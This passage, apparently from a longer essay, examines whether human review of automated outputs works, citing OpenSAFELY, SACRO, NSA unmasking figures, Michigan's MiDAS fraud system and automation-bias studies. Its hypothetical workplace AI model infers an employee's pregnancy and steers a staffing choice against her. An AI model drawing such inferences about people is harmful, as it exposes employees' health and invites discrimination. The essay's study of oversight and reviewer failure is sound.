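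OpenSAFELY also has two trained people check each output independently. If each misses 10% of unsafe outputs and their misses are unrelated, only 1% will get past both. But if half of each checker's misses involve clues that neither would recognise, just over 5% will get past both. The second reviewer of Joan's case should therefore know different things from the first. For example, one might know the manager's department and the other might know about antenatal care. The drawback is that two people read about Joan instead of one.

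Software can do part of the checking. With SACRO (Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs), a British set of tools, researchers produce tables using special versions of their normal commands. The program counts the people behind each cell, tests whether one contributor dominates a total, and marks the table as passing, failing or needing review. The researcher can suppress the risky cells or request an exception and give a reason. A human checker sees the table, the test results and any reason together, and decides. The tests work because the program has access to the data behind each cell. A sentence about Joan's availability has no comparable count behind it, so a company could adopt the procedure but not most of the tests.

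Trained models are harder to check than tables. Some, including support vector machines, store some of the original records, so anyone who receives the model receives those records too. Others may let an attacker work out whether a particular person was in the training data. GRAIMATTER, a British project that published recommendations in 2022, advised facilities to assess these risks before releasing a model. A companion package, SACRO-ML, runs simulated attacks on the model and reports the results to the checkers, though passing shows only that those attacks failed. Attacking an output before release still seems a better test than reading it, and the second model that plays Joan's manager is based on the same idea.

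Facilities seldom publish how often their checkers wrongly release something, so it is hard to say how well the checking works. They also have an advantage over employers, because their researchers take training, sign agreements and can lose access if they try to identify someone. Joan's manager can read an answer without any of these safeguards.

### Masked names in intelligence reports

American intelligence agencies often come across Americans while watching foreigners. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the ODNI, the office that coordinates the agencies, explains how they handle these Americans' names. In its reports, the National Security Agency (NSA) generally replaces a name with a phrase such as "a named U.S. person", a term that also covers permanent residents and some companies. An authorised recipient may then ask for the name, which officials call unmasking.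 Only a designated NSA official can approve the request. The recipient must need the name for their work, and the release must fit one of the listed reasons, for instance that the name is necessary to understand the intelligence. The NSA gives the name only to the person who asked.

All 18 agencies and offices in the intelligence community must have a procedure for such requests and must count them. The 2025 figures do not include one agency.

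| Requests | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received | 10,693 | 12,613 | 14,174 |
| Approved, at least in part | 9,757 | 11,796 | 13,380 |
| Denied in full | 290 | 300 | 239 |
| Withdrawn | 215 | 333 | 381 |
| Still pending | 431 | 184 | 174 |

Officials approved 98% of the requests they decided in 2025. They may approve almost anything, or staff who have to justify a request may rarely make a bad one. To find out which, someone would have to judge a sample of the requests again without knowing the first decision. The Justice Department and ODNI review the NSA's releases for compliance with its rules, which is a more useful check than the approval rate.

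The number of requests also doesn't show how many people each one affects. The NSA unmasked 24,487 identities at the request of other agencies, up from 12,873 the year before, in reports based on Section 702, a law on surveillance of foreigners abroad. ODNI attributes the increase to a single report on foreign hackers' attempts to break into critical infrastructure. An employer should therefore count the employees whose information its reviewers release, as well as the drafts.

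A company could copy the order of events, first giving the recipient a version without the name and then requiring a written explanation of why that is not enough. This would work for a report to head office on expected absences, which is useful without names, but not for a manager with a team of six, who could easily guess which member "will probably take maternity leave".

### Fraud findings in Michigan

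Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a program called MiDAS to detect benefit fraud. It compared claims with other records, such as employer-reported wages, and issued most fraud findings without any employee's involvement. The penalty could be four times the overpaid benefits. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that the $47 million system ran for nearly two years without active human oversight. Because of a fault in importing data, it often issued these findings without all the necessary information.

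The widely quoted 93% figure comes from a first, partial review, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) also reported. At that point the state had looked at 22,427 of about 53,600 cases, according to the Associated Press (2017). The complete review is more informative and gives a lower figure. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency says in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) that it re-examined 62,784 penalties that nobody had appealed.

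| How the agency first decided | Cases | Findings of fraud reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The error rate was half as high in the cases referred to investigators. Investigators may have helped, but the agency did not refer cases to them at random, and the referred cases may have been stronger from the start. Even in the second row, nearly half of the findings were overturned, although a person had handled them. The agency reviewed its own work in both rows, under pressure from a lawsuit and from Congress, so its standard in 2017 may have been more generous than before.

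The kind of mistake matters most for inference policies. In most of the reversed cases, the agency says, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended any fraud. Their dishonesty had been inferred from a real discrepancy in the records. In other cases, employers had reported wages by the quarter, and the agency later found that the person had not earned them in the weeks of the claim. An assistant that concludes from Joan's half-days that she lacks commitment would make the same kind of mistake, because it would be guessing her motive from something she really did.

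Nobody at the agency had to check which weeks a person had worked, or ask for an explanation and consider it. According to the claimants' account, as summarised by a federal appeals court in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), the program instead sent a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to online accounts that people had stopped using, and treated a failure to reply within ten days as grounds for a finding of fraud. People could appeal, but only if they had seen the accusation. Joan's right to object would likewise be of little use if the only notice went to a page she never opens.

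The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency set about refunding more than $20.8 million. In *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud cases* (2017), it also promised to keep delaying collection while an appeal was pending. Bringing people back into the process did not solve everything. Michigan Capitol Confidential, a think tank's news site, reports that a state audit of the years after 2020 found staff had manually reviewed and closed nearly all of 300,000 fraud referrals. But about 800,000 fraud investigations were open in December 2022, and the agency had made no payments in almost 80% of them. Some of those claims were presumably fraudulent, but honest claimants in the same queue had to wait for their money.

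### Whether people catch a machine's mistakes

The investigators' 44% raises the possibility that human review fails even when it takes place. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, makes that case in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies, some of which restrict decisions made solely by computer, some of which require that officials be able to overrule the computer, and some of which require human involvement to be "meaningful", as the legal tests in Colorado and the EU do. Green argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies require, and that the policies make matters worse by reassuring the public about algorithms that should not be in use and by shifting the blame for mistakes to the official who makes the final decision.

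Experiments support the first part of this argument fairly well. In a 1999 study by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored instruments in a simulated flight. Students without a computer aid responded correctly to 97% of a set of events. Students whose aid failed to report those events responded correctly to only 59%, although the instruments were in front of them.

Experience only partly protects reviewers from wrong automated suggestions. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every experience level chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct in 20% of cases and the most experienced in 45%.

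A 2025 study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre examined decisions more like the one about the March project. About 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. They followed a discriminatory system's recommendations about as readily as a fair one's. A personnel officer who checked the assistant's choice of Priya might therefore not notice that it disadvantaged pregnant employees, particularly if each recommendation looked reasonable by itself.

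The best evidence that people do not simply follow automated conclusions comes from a real workplace. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about suspected child neglect see a computer's risk score before they decide whether to investigate. A technical fault caused the program to show wrong scores for some families. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it. The study covers only one office, and the errors were not randomly assigned, but the staff were trained and had real responsibility, unlike the participants in most experiments.

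They had also spoken to the caller, which gave them information the program did not have, and that may be the main reason for the difference. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments in 2024 and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two did alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

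This result is a problem for privacy reviews, because replacing Joan's name with a code and hiding her receipts leaves the reviewer knowing less than the assistant. That makes it hard for the reviewer to judge whether Priya is the better choice. The reviewer may still judge well what a manager would infer from "away from March", because that depends on knowing how people in offices talk and what they notice.

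### How far better conditions help

Defenders of human review reply that these failures come from bad conditions, and that reviewers would do much better with training, enough time, authority to overrule the machine, and regular measurement of their errors. Some of the evidence for this is encouraging, but there is little of it.

Training seems to work best when people see the machine make mistakes. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey found in 2008 that people who had seen an aid fail during practice checked its later advice more thoroughly, though some still followed a wrong diagnosis. General training about AI seems less effective. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training diagnosed six written cases with help from a language model. Those given deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73%, compared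 with 85% for those given none. All the doctors had the training, so the trial cannot show whether they would have done worse without it.

Extra time helps people if they use it to think for themselves. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested this with 199 people who had to improve meals by replacing an ingredient. Participants relied less on wrong suggestions if they had to make their own choice first, wait for the AI's suggestion or ask for it. They liked these arrangements least, which suggests that busy reviewers would try to avoid them. For flagged drafts, the company could show the reviewer the text and ask what a manager would conclude from it before showing the second model's estimate.

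Extra work can also make reviewers less careful. In a 2025 experiment with 2,784 people, Jacob Beck and colleagues found that requiring some participants to correct the AI errors they found, instead of only marking them, made them more likely to accept wrong suggestions. A company would create the same incentive if it required a written reason for withholding a draft but not for releasing it, so it should require a short reason for either decision.

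The evidence that reviewers' authority matters comes mainly from Allegheny County, where staff could overrule the score and did. The effect of their authority is hard to separate from the effects of their experience and their knowledge of the call. The Michigan investigators presumably had authority too, but their reversal rate was still 44%.

Research into rare targets gives one reason to measure errors. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to search cluttered images for tools. Volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Correct flags are also rare in the workload calculation, so tired reviewers might miss many of them. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues reduced the misses by mixing in short periods with frequent targets and immediate feedback. Airports similarly insert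 images of fictitious weapons among X-rays of real luggage.

Together, these studies make it likely that better conditions reduce mistakes, but not that they reduce them to a tolerable level. Most were short experiments with volunteers who had little at stake. None of them asked reviewers to judge what a third person could infer from a text.

Green's proposal, which suits this uncertainty, would require an agency that wants to use an algorithm to first justify it and present evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then have a say. Joan's employer could adopt the first step. Before relying on its reviewers, it could mix 200 invented drafts that hint at a sensitive conclusion into the ordinary flags. If reviewers withheld 180 of them, the true rate at which they withhold such drafts would probably be between 85% and 93%. The company could then decide whether that rate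 was good enough for conclusions about health, or whether the assistant should stop drafting such answers.
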